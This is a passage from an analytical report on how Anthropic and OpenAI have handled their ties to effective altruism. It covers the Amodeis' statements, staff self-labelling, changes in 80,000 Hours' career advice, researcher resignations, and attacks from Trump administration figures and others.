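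The second group has the better argument about relevance, since her view of EA affects how people judge the company and the page states it plainly. But the page supports the critics' case less than they seemed to think. A page from October 2017 can't show that she still identified with EA in 2025, so it doesn't contradict her second sentence. It does count against the first, because it shows that she once understood EA well enough to explain it to her guests. Her marriage to Karnofsky and her remark about Dario on a podcast also count against the first, so the critics could have made nearly their whole case without mentioning the wedding.

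### A political ideology without the affiliation

A year later Daniela Amodei gave a better answer in a *Time* article, *The Most Disruptive Company in the World*. The forum user anormative noticed it the day the article was published and called it "a notable change" from her comments to *Wired*. The article went online on 11 March 2026, according to *TIME誌が語るAnthropic* (2026), a blog post about it by the vendor OneKey. It also ran in the print issue of 6 April.

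Amodei compared her position to that of people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" without having a political affiliation. Of the five kinds of denial, she was making two, rejecting the identity and the community, while admitting some of the beliefs. She did not say which beliefs, and the quotation does not address institutional ties or the company's origins. The profile covered both and said that Anthropic had deep roots in effective altruism.

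The analogy is fair up to a point. Most people would rightly describe someone who agrees with a green party about climate change and occasionally votes for it, but never joins, as sympathetic but unaffiliated. Suppose, though, that her husband had helped found the party, her brother had been one of its first fifty members, party donors had provided much of her company's early funding, and a party official had recently helped choose its directors. She could still truthfully say that she wasn't affiliated, but her listeners would want to know about these ties before deciding how independent she was. Party membership is also easier to check, since parties, unlike EA, keep lists of their members.

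Commenters disagreed about what had changed. One thought that her underlying position was the same and that both statements were reputation management after FTX. Another believed that people had laughed at the *Wired* quotations so much that the company could no longer maintain its old account, although he also thought the new one was more accurate. The commenter anormative took the new statement to mean roughly that the Amodeis were "'lowercase' effective altruists", people who share the aim but not the community or its organisations. anormative did not think speculating about motives was helpful, but found the new statement clearly better than the previous one.

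The commenters all compared 2026 with 2025. The comparison with 2023 is at least as interesting, because what the Amodeis told Roose then is nearly the position Daniela Amodei described to *Time*. The 2025 *Wired* quotations are the exception. Perhaps the company tried a harder line that year and gave it up, as the less charitable commenters suspect, or perhaps she held the same view throughout and expressed it badly or incompletely in the one interview that people remember. The three published statements aren't enough to tell which.

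### Looking for Dario Amodei's own denial

Dario's statements about the label are harder to assess because few are available in his own words. Curi and Caputo reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had been working to distance itself from EA, and that Dario had insisted in press interviews that he was not a member. For the second claim, they linked to an article in *Vanity Fair*.

The *Vanity Fair* article can't support the claim that Amodei denied being an effective altruist. Its "interview" with him is text generated with Claude, so none of the answers are his own words, and they don't seem to include a denial anyway. A reader who saw only the Axios report would reasonably assume that he had made the denial to the magazine. He may well have said something similar to another reporter, which would be consistent with what Roose wrote in 2023. But Roose paraphrased both siblings together,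 and his wording doesn't show whether Dario denied an identity, a membership or a set of beliefs.

Even if Dario actually denied membership, the denial would be hard to test. Critics could point to his early Giving What We Can pledge, and he could reply that he had promised to give and had never joined anything else. His sister's statement to *Wired* gave critics specific words to check, but for Dario they have had to rely mostly on his friends, his housing and his early donations.

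## Effects on recruiting and on what staff say about themselves

For most people who work at OpenAI or Anthropic, effective altruism (EA) comes up in job interviews, at parties and in online profiles rather than in magazine interviews. Since FTX collapsed, people with ties to the movement have commonly called themselves "EA-adjacent", which acknowledges that they share some of EA's ideas or contacts but declines the name. Their reasons are fairly easy to find because they have argued about them at length, but it is much harder to find out whether dropping the name changed who works at the two companies.

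### Why people say "EA-adjacent"

After *Wired* quoted Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell in 2025, a member of the effective altruism movement argued on the EA Forum that people's reluctance to acknowledge their ties to it was a kind of trauma. According to the post, people who had happily called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 stopped doing so, although most hadn't changed their minds about the ideas or the people. They had a selfish reason to avoid the name, since its reputation had worsened. But evasive answers tend to backfire, because anyone who asks about a person's EA connections probably knows about them already. It would be better to give a short, honest answer, such as saying that one was involved for some years, likes the core ideas and sees one's company's work as separate.

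The writer thought clever people chose the worse answer because they were still in shock. Early members had watched a student philosophy club grow into a movement with tens of thousands of participants and more than $40 billion behind it. Within days, the movement lost over half that money and its most famous supporter. The early members came to believe the world blamed EA for FTX, though most people had barely heard of EA. Other members then copied them and found strategic-sounding reasons afterwards.

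The evidence supports about half of the writer's speculation. Rethink Priorities estimates that 1–2% of US adults can explain effective altruism, which fits the claim that members overestimated public hostility. But some of the people who matter to an AI company loudly blamed the movement for Sam Altman's removal, so an engineer in San Francisco could have good reason to avoid the label even if it would cause no trouble elsewhere.

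Forum members who replied gave several other explanations. One thought that disagreement about AI mattered more than FTX, at least for people at Anthropic. Many effective altruists who work on AI risk think it is still an open question whether anyone should try to build AGI, and people who take a job at Anthropic have mostly settled that question for themselves. On this account, Anthropic employees who call themselves "EA-adjacent" are describing their views honestly.

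The name can also give a false impression. A development economist on the forum uses it with other economists, who take it to mean an interest in cost-effectiveness. The economist avoids it with strangers in the San Francisco Bay Area, who would take it to mean a worry about AI risk that the economist doesn't have. This is a good reason for someone who works on malaria to avoid the name, but a weaker one for a safety researcher at an AI lab, because the strangers' assumption would be roughly correct.

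Some people avoid labels on principle. They advise keeping one's identity small, because people find it hard to think clearly about a belief once it has become part of who they are. Effective altruists were similarly describing EA as a question, not an ideology, before FTX collapsed, and one British member recalled that many people working on EA causes already declined the name before 2020. A critic objected that people can use a label and then qualify it, so saying "I don't do labels" mostly withholds information.

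A related worry is seeming biased. If a New York Yankees fan predicts that the Yankees will win the World Series, listeners discount the prediction, though they might take it seriously from someone who merely follows baseball. Similarly, a researcher who wants a minister or a colleague to believe a warning about AI has a reason not to mention belonging to a movement known for such warnings. But the audience may want to know about the connection so they can judge whether the researcher is biased.

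These explanations predict different timing. If people avoided the name only because they disliked labels or disagreed about AI, the habit should not have jumped in November 2022. Forum members on both sides seem to agree that it became stronger after FTX, so reputation probably explains a good part of the change. It can't explain all of it, since the norm predates the collapse. One person said they couldn't tell which motive was theirs, and suspected that people believe the most flattering explanation of their own behavior.

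For some people, "EA adjacent" is accurate. One man in his forties first learned about EA from the FTX scandal, partly by reading Caroline Ellison's old blog. He has since given 5% of his income to effective charities, but he has serious doubts about utilitarianism and has never been to an EA conference. Some insiders have kept the full name. In *Neel Nanda's quick takes*, Nanda responded to the argument by announcing that he still identifies as an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent". He leads a research team at Google DeepMind, so someone at a leading AI company can use the name openly, though DeepMind has less history with the movement to explain than Anthropic has.

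### Who bears the cost

Several effective altruists have described the movement's reputation as a commons, a shared resource that everyone can use and nobody in particular has to maintain. Each person who avoids the name escapes the embarrassment and keeps the training, contacts and job leads the movement supplied, but the movement loses a respectable member it could have pointed to.

If everyone with ties to EA drops the name to help their own career, they can all end up worse off. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people have such ties. Each time one of them drops the name, that person gains 3 points of career benefit, but the name becomes slightly more disreputable and all 100 people lose 0.1 points each. Dropping it leaves that person 2.9 points ahead, so each of them has a reason to do it. But if all 100 do, each gains 3 points and loses 10, for a net loss of 7.

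If members keep quiet about successes, they harm others in EA, because the public will mostly hear the name in connection with scandals. Reporters look up everyone's affiliations when something goes badly wrong, but nobody mentions that a project's founder came through EA when it goes well.

Individuals who use the name can also lose opportunities. A full-time organiser for the movement in Switzerland, who made this case for openness, reported that speakers had turned down her events for public relations reasons, and that one had offered to come if the event had different branding. An employer also once decided not to hire her, partly because of her affiliation. She still thought openness was better in the long run, and gave the example of an AI governance group that had always been frank about its EA founders and funding. After OpenAI's board crisis, the group's outside contacts asked it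 to help them understand what had happened, and didn't seem to trust it less. This is only one favourable example, and the person who chose it works to build the movement.

Other members questioned whether people who avoid the name are free riders. The term seems odd for someone who gives away a tenth of her income or works for much less than she could earn elsewhere. One commenter objected to expecting ordinary members to risk their careers because of decisions by the movement's most powerful people. He also pointed out that some large funders and events linked to EA disclaim the name whenever it suits them. Another thought EA's ideas would spread better without a brand, since people listen less to a group they see as a rival.

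The last objection matters most for the AI companies because it concerns hiring. If engineers who have never met an effective altruist now worry about AI risk, the companies can recruit safety-minded staff even as the movement's reputation worsens. If the commons argument is right, the supply of such people will eventually shrink. But engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes was growing again in 2025, when Anthropic's leaders were still declining to call themselves effective altruists.

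### Anthropic's growth from 40 people to 5,000

According to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (*Fortune*, 28 November 2026), most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from EA. The company now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of AI systems that "put safety and humans at the center".

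Growth on this scale would have diluted EA's presence regardless of what anyone said about the label. Anthropic had around 40 employees in the spring of 2022. Even if all of them had been effective altruists and had stayed, they would make up less than 1% of the staff today. The movement could not easily have supplied the rest. A little over 11,000 people worldwide have taken the lifetime Giving What We Can pledge, and Anthropic would have to employ more than a fifth of them to fill half of its jobs.

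The share of effective altruists on staff can also fall while their number rises. If, hypothetically, 20 of a company's first 40 employees were effective altruists and 500 of its 5,000 employees are now, the share would have dropped from 50% to 10% while the number rose 25 times. A longtime employee could then correctly say that the office felt much less like EA, while a recruiter could correctly say that the company was hiring more effective altruists than ever.

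No public data isolates the EA label's effect on hiring, and pay rose along with headcount. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a jobs site on the movement's website, advertised a security engineering post at Anthropic in 2026 with a salary of $320,000 to $405,000, which would attract many people who had no interest in EA. The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 probably gave safety researchers a reason to prefer Anthropic, but also gave Anthropic's staff a reason to avoid the EA label.

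Properly testing the effect on recruiting would require Anthropic's records of where applicants heard about the job and who turned down offers and why, from both before and after the Amodeis rejected the effective altruist label in 2023. Google DeepMind might serve as a comparison because it had no similar label to drop, but it was competing for the same researchers, and the OpenAI crisis affected its hiring too.

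Anthropic still advertises jobs where effective altruists and safety researchers will see them. *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruiting post on a forum popular with the safety community, asks for people with a strong machine-learning background who want to work on "difficult and impactful safety problems", but doesn't require specific safety experience. The post emphasizes the importance of the problem, which appeals to effective altruists and to many other people. Joe Carlsmith gave a similar reason for leaving Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic. He wrote that working there might be the best way he could help the transition to advanced AI go well, though he wasn't confident that it was.

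### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours, the careers group that helped Dustin Li decide to work at Anthropic, provides the best public record of how EA sends people to the labs. Its advice on working there became steadily more wary between 2023 and 2026, for reasons unrelated to whether the companies used the EA label.

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* told readers that "many roles" had high potential to reduce the risks from AI, but warned that some could do substantial harm. The group rewrote the advice in August 2024, and the current version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), attributes that potential to "some" roles instead of "many". When 80,000 Hours posted the new version on the EA Forum, it explained that events since the first version had made it more concerned.

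The main argument against these jobs is that most of them speed up the arrival of very powerful AI, leaving less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours applies this argument to sales, marketing and operations as well as to research on bigger models. It advises readers to avoid such roles unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about its success. It makes an exception for work aimed directly at the dangers, such as alignment research or protecting models from theft, because that work can reduce risk even at a company that is making things worse overall.

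It also rejects the common excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway. A company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, and the high salaries suggest that talented people are scarce. If so, a label that put off even a few excellent candidates could have hurt the companies, although nobody has shown that it did.

In the summer of 2024, the manager of the 80,000 Hours job board said the board had cut its OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work. Some forum members wanted it to drop OpenAI entirely. They argued that a listing works as an endorsement despite any disclaimer, and that OpenAI could call almost any job "alignment". The manager answered that the board lists opportunities and doesn't endorse employers, and that the world is better off if even a reckless company keeps its models from leaking. He said he would reconsider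 listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year.

By March 2026, 80,000 Hours was telling readers that it did not recommend "almost any roles" at OpenAI, above a list of 30 safety, policy and security jobs there. By November, its page on Anthropic was at least as harsh. It said the frontier companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and called this "gambling with our future". It told readers to take a safety job at one of these companies only if they could argue confidently for the job's impact and had tested that argument on other people. That same month, 80,000 Hours listed 39 safety, policy and security jobs at Anthropic, 28 at OpenAI and 28 at Google DeepMind.

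The criticism of Anthropic is somewhat credible because 80,000 Hours has reasons to go easy on the company. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, and it discloses Holden Karnofsky's ties to both that funder and Anthropic's president. By late 2026, the criticism also gave effective altruists a much stronger reason to stay away from Anthropic than hurt feelings about the company distancing itself from effective altruism.

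Yet the effective altruism movement was steering more of its people towards AI than before. 80,000 Hours made AI its main focus in 2025, and *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It kept "building effective altruism" as a category, so it was not hiding its origins. Since the 2025 change, about 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI, and 8% only or mostly on other jobs. These figures count clicks, not hires, but they make it unlikely that the labs drove the movement's job-seekers away from AI by distancing themselves from the label.

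### The researchers who left OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI lost several of its best-known safety researchers in 2024, some months after an executive had written on Slack about the need for more "independence". Many of OpenAI's safety staff had been early adherents of EA, but the reasons on record for the departures are unrelated to the executive's message.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, both resigned in May, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. The team had worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power, but 80,000 Hours reports that staff who left complained that they lacked support and didn't get that computing power. In a post quoted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These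 complaints are about resources and priorities, and do not by themselves show that OpenAI was hostile to EA.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on preparing for AGI, left later that year. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he called the position essentially his dream job. He had stayed up all night writing about OpenAI when it launched in 2015, and had decided even earlier to devote his life to something close to its mission. Someone with this history could have cared just as much about the mission if the company had had no ties to EA.

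Former employees' silence about EA is only weak evidence that it played no part in their leaving. Until May 2024, when a public outcry ended the practice, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention that they had signed. Anyone who left before then may have had complaints they couldn't make.

Several former employees kept working on AI safety elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, less than a year after its founders told the *New York Times* that they rejected the EA label. Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, and Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours, the EA movement's careers group, once helped staff frontier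 AI companies and now also advises their employees on how to use their influence from inside or outside. Its *What should you do next?* cites Kokotajlo and Leung as examples for people still working at those companies.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had held a junior post for four months, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which reported that his warning on X received 142 million views within about a day and a half. Leike's resignation post had received 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His warning reached about a million people.

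Coxon's reported reasons were the danger of superintelligence and the race to build it. Neither Axios nor Lichtenberg suggests that EA, or Anthropic's attitude to the label, influenced his decision. He joined about three years after the Amodeis had rejected the label, so the rejection evidently didn't keep away everyone with strong fears about AI.

The size of the audience is a poor guide to how many safety-minded people Anthropic is losing. Lichtenberg attributes the reaction largely to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres that year, and to repetition, which makes claims seem more plausible. Coxon and Sharma are two people out of more than 5,000. Others may have left quietly, and Anthropic could have a serious retention problem or almost none.

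The colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon are more informative, because they were senior and stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, both safety researchers there, also backed Coxon, and Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic cofounders, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Staff who would hesitate to call themselves effective altruists in an interview were evidently willing to say publicly that their own industry might cause human extinction.

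The fact that they stayed counts against the idea that Anthropic drove out people with these beliefs when its leaders stepped back from EA. It doesn't prove that they were content. 80,000 Hours warns that pay at these companies often rewards people for staying, and that some employees stay longer than they think they should.

Relations with safety researchers outside the company were worse. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who cofounded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed.

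## The label as a political accusation, October 2025 to December 2026

The Trump administration criticized Anthropic for belonging to the AI safety community, though some safety researchers thought the company had moved too far from it. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, responded to a post by Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark by writing on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

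Regulatory capture means that a company bends the rules of its industry to its own advantage. Sacks was therefore accusing Anthropic of greed, and his quoted words don't mention effective altruism. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) interpreted the core of the charge as the claim that talk of AI safety is merely a commercial tactic. Later critics of EA treat the same talk as an ideology. The two accusations are hard to reconcile because, although a company can believe in a danger and also profit from rules against it, someone who thinks the fear is fake doesn't need a philosophy to explain it.

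According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*, Sacks saw Anthropic as one of a group of "AI doomers" using regulation to slow progress, and had also taken its hiring of three Biden administration officials as a sign that it would not go along with his agenda.

### What Amodei answered

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei published a much longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that there had been "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policy stances" and took them up in turn:

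- On relations with the government, he cited a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI plan, and a conversation he had had with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania.
- On partisanship, he said that Anthropic hired Republicans and Democrats alike and had former senior Trump officials on an advisory council.
- On startups, he pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported, SB 53, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.
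- On "woke" AI, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most competitors' models.

In his statement, he agreed warmly with Vice President JD Vance and did not name Sacks. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* noted that he never explicitly said why he felt the need to write it. He also wrote nothing about effective altruism, the company's early investors or Bankman-Fried.

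Sacks's posts, as reported, concerned regulation and startups, and a chief executive who brings up an association nobody has mentioned mostly publicises it, so it would be unfair to count the reply's silence on EA as another evasion. The reply does show which accusations Anthropic thought worth answering that autumn, and EA was not among them. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, the LinkedIn cofounder who had left OpenAI's board in 2023, came to Anthropic's defence.

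### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

EA entered the dispute about three weeks later, when Sacks turned from Anthropic to the funders of AI safety work. He argued on X that donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI through what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, described his target as a network of effective altruist billionaires. The sources she quotes don't make clear whether Sacks himself named the movement in that post.

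Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules for advanced AI. She traced much of the groups' funding to a few donors connected with EA, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and put the total at more than $1 billion. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also among Anthropic's first investors, so attacks on the donors could easily extend to the company.

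The amounts can be roughly checked, and EA donors have paid for a large part of the field. Sacks's claim about their effect on public opinion is much weaker. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to be evidence of what a particular group of donors did.

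Open Philanthropy answered that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on them. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a popular newsletter about EA, said more bluntly that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks claimed, and that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He added that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people agree that it exists. Adelstein's logic is stronger, although knowing who paid for research still helps readers decide how closely to check it.

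### The Pentagon and "Americanism"

Four months after Amodei cited the Defense Department agreement as proof of good relations, the department and Anthropic were in a dispute over the use of Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that would cut it off from military contractors.

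In his post, copied to the EA Forum in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026), Hegseth accused Anthropic and Amodei of "duplicity" and of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" as cover while they tried to bully the armed forces into giving way. He also referred to the company's "defective altruism". More than two and a half years earlier, the Amodeis had told the New York Times that they rejected the label.

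Hegseth's description doesn't fit the dispute very well. One commenter on Peacock's post, a critic of Hegseth, pointed out that Anthropic didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle, but thought the technology wasn't reliable enough yet. A person could object to unreliable weapons, or to surveillance of Americans, without having heard of EA. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI. Hegseth used EA as a label for that public criticism.

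Relations improved for a time. Axios (2026) asked Trump in June whether he considered Anthropic or Amodei a threat to national security, and he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." Sacks had left his White House post by August, but Fortune (2026) reported that on the podcast he cohosts, he again accused Amodei of regulatory capture and called his reported ambitions for Anthropic "hubristic."

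In September, after Amodei, Sam Altman and other industry leaders had called for slower development, several officials attacked EA within days of one another. A Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Trump himself called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, collected these remarks and also told readers that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei had identified as an effective altruist. (Some later coverage ran Hegseth's words alongside the September ones, which makes the campaign look a little more concentrated than it was.)

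Conservative commentators took up the accusation. Strom (2026) titled an article *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. Whether he was a "spiritual" godfather is a matter of opinion, but the financial claim has some basis. Bankman-Fried led the company's 2022 funding round, though by Amodei's account Bankman-Fried's shares had no votes.

EA was an easy political target. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left, 75% were white and about 69% were men, with an average age of 32. Some members have also argued for open borders. Forlini presents the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before Congress acts on it, which is a plausible inference about motive. If that was the aim, it had not clearly succeeded with the public.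 In a recent Politico poll, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

### The memo of September 2026

The most detailed attack was a private memo about EA. On 24 September Curi and Caputo reported in Axios that it had begun circulating inside the White House that week. Its author, whom they didn't name, was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House, so the memo was neither government policy nor an official finding. The adviser had written it with Trump in mind, but the Axios article does not establish that Trump read it.

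The adviser said effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The memo lists Dario Amodei among the people who "built" the movement's network, and mentions Daniela Amodei and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, under the phrase "The Anthropic knot". Much of the rest is about values. The adviser wrote that EA puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and, most recently, possible machine minds over Americans.

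Some of these claims can be compared with the record.

| Claim, as Axios reported it | What anyone can check | What the adviser added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei helped to build the network | He gave through GiveWell in 2009, advised Open Philanthropy and took the Giving What We Can pledge early | "Built" turns an early supporter into a founder |
| The family forms an "Anthropic knot" | Karnofsky cofounded GiveWell, led Open Philanthropy and married Daniela Amodei | "Knot" hints at joint control, which a marriage can't establish |
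| EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" | EA donors funded much AI safety research, and 80,000 Hours sent people into the field | "Pipeline" implies a single design, and "doom" prejudges the worry |
| EA ranks foreigners, shrimp, future people and machine minds too high | Effective altruists work on or write about all four | "Over" misstates most of the reasoning |
| Bankman-Fried belongs in the story | He was EA's best-known donor and led Anthropic's 2022 round | The memo mentions him without connecting him to the values it attacks |

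Most of the memo's force depends on the word "over". Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs $5,000 to save a life in a poor country and $500,000 to save one in the United States. A donor with $1 million can save 200 people abroad or two at home. If she counts every life equally, she will send all of it abroad. She has no preference for foreigners, although a hostile observer will say she does. A voter who thinks Americans should look after one another first might still dislike her choice. The adviser was closer to the truth about future people, since longtermists often do put them ahead of a guaranteed benefit to people alive today.

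The claim about a pipeline leaves out everyone who came to worry about AI in some other way. Curi and Caputo noted that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also called that month for slowing down. Trump's allies still treated Amodei as the main spokesman for AI safety, and sources told the two reporters that his politics made him an easy foil.

Axios's own summary of the family tie is also slightly inaccurate. It describes Karnofsky as having once led a philanthropy "dedicated to AI safety", but Open Philanthropy funded many other causes, including global health. Axios also leaves out that he was by then working at Anthropic, a stronger connection than his old job.

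The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but Curi and Caputo pointed out that the adviser did not directly tie any of them to Amodei. Guilt by association is much more effective when readers make the connection themselves, because Amodei then has no statement about him to deny.

To give the company's side, the two reporters wrote that Anthropic "has been working to distance itself" from EA, citing the Wired quotations from 2025 and Dario Amodei's reported insistence that he was not a member. The disavowals gave journalists a response to print with the accusation, but they were eighteen months old. The article did not include Daniela Amodei's fuller answer to Time, in which she granted that her views overlapped with EA's.

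Some of the hostility had little to do with EA, and no statement about the movement would have resolved it. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president, as one senior official put it. People around the White House also thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats and "strange Californians".

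### Critics outside Trump's circle

A Democratic donor shared some Republicans' dislike of the movement, telling Curi and Caputo, "What they believe is crazy. And it's dangerous." The donor, a technology entrepreneur with money in an AI company, was also dismissive of the movement's arguments on AI safety. Because the donor spoke anonymously, the remark is evidence that such opinions exist among Democrats, but not of how common they are. Khosla wrote something similar in 2023, when he blamed the "religion" of OpenAI's directors for endangering a company he had invested in. Both had a financial reason to want AI companies left alone, though they may still have been sincere.

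By November, criticism was also coming from the other direction. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement was too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead. Williams and the Trump adviser agree that EA and Anthropic are entangled, but the adviser thinks this discredits the company's warnings about AI, while Williams thinks it makes the movement unfit to act on them.

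### OpenAI and the people who fund its critics

In 2025, during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several small non-profits that had criticised its plan to become more like a conventional company, seeking to find out who funded them. They included Encode, a three-person policy group that had worked on SB 53, and the Midas Project. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted all his communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, according to The Decoder.

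Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said that the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them". She wanted to know whether their backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors" worth billions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. That description fits Musk, who owns a competing AI company and whom OpenAI plainly meant. It would also fit Moskovitz and Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic. But O'Leary did not name them or mention effective altruism, so it would be a guess to say she was alluding to it.

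The groups denied that Musk funded them, which was the easiest part of the accusation to deny. Fortune (2025) reported that Encode told OpenAI it would hand over no documents because Musk didn't fund it, and heard nothing more. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, said Encode was simply trying to make AI development open and responsible, and called any suggestion otherwise "false and a distraction". Johnston said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk was paying him, he would have answered, "man I wish". These answers leave open who else funded the groups, though a small charity has no particular duty to disclose its donors because a large company wants to know.

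A dispute over journalism came closer to the EA label. OpenAI complained privately to NBC News that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a fellowship programme that places reporters in newsrooms, had paid the reporter who wrote a story about the company. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) quotes Semafor's account of the complaint, in which OpenAI's representatives pointed out that Tarbell gets some of its money from the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI and appeared in the story. They described a specific conflict of interest, and again their reported words don't include EA.

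Others supplied the label, including the Washington Examiner, whose *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* listed four of Tarbell's funders and described them all as strongly connected to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy and the EA Infrastructure Fund were among the four. In Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tarbell said it kept a "strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor. Outsiders can't inspect such a firewall, but the funders' names were public, so editors and readers could at least take them into account.

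OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has a reputation for this style of argument. In Transformer's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, a friend and former colleague imagined him promising to sue every non-profit funded by a competing billionaire. The friend, not Lehane, said this, and described the billionaires as competitors, not effective altruists. Leading the Future, a political fund tied to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, similarly warned of a "vast force" trying to slow AI down. OpenAI itself says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that, unlike many technology companies, it has neither started nor funded a political action committee.

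In the documented cases, OpenAI made accusations about its competitors' money, and commentators sometimes attached the EA label to them. Anthropic was openly spending on politics, so anyone who wanted to show that an AI company was paying for influence no longer needed to trace it through EA. In a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026, groups including one that Anthropic backed spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, while Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to a candidate whom neither side had supported.

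### Did the disavowals help or hurt?

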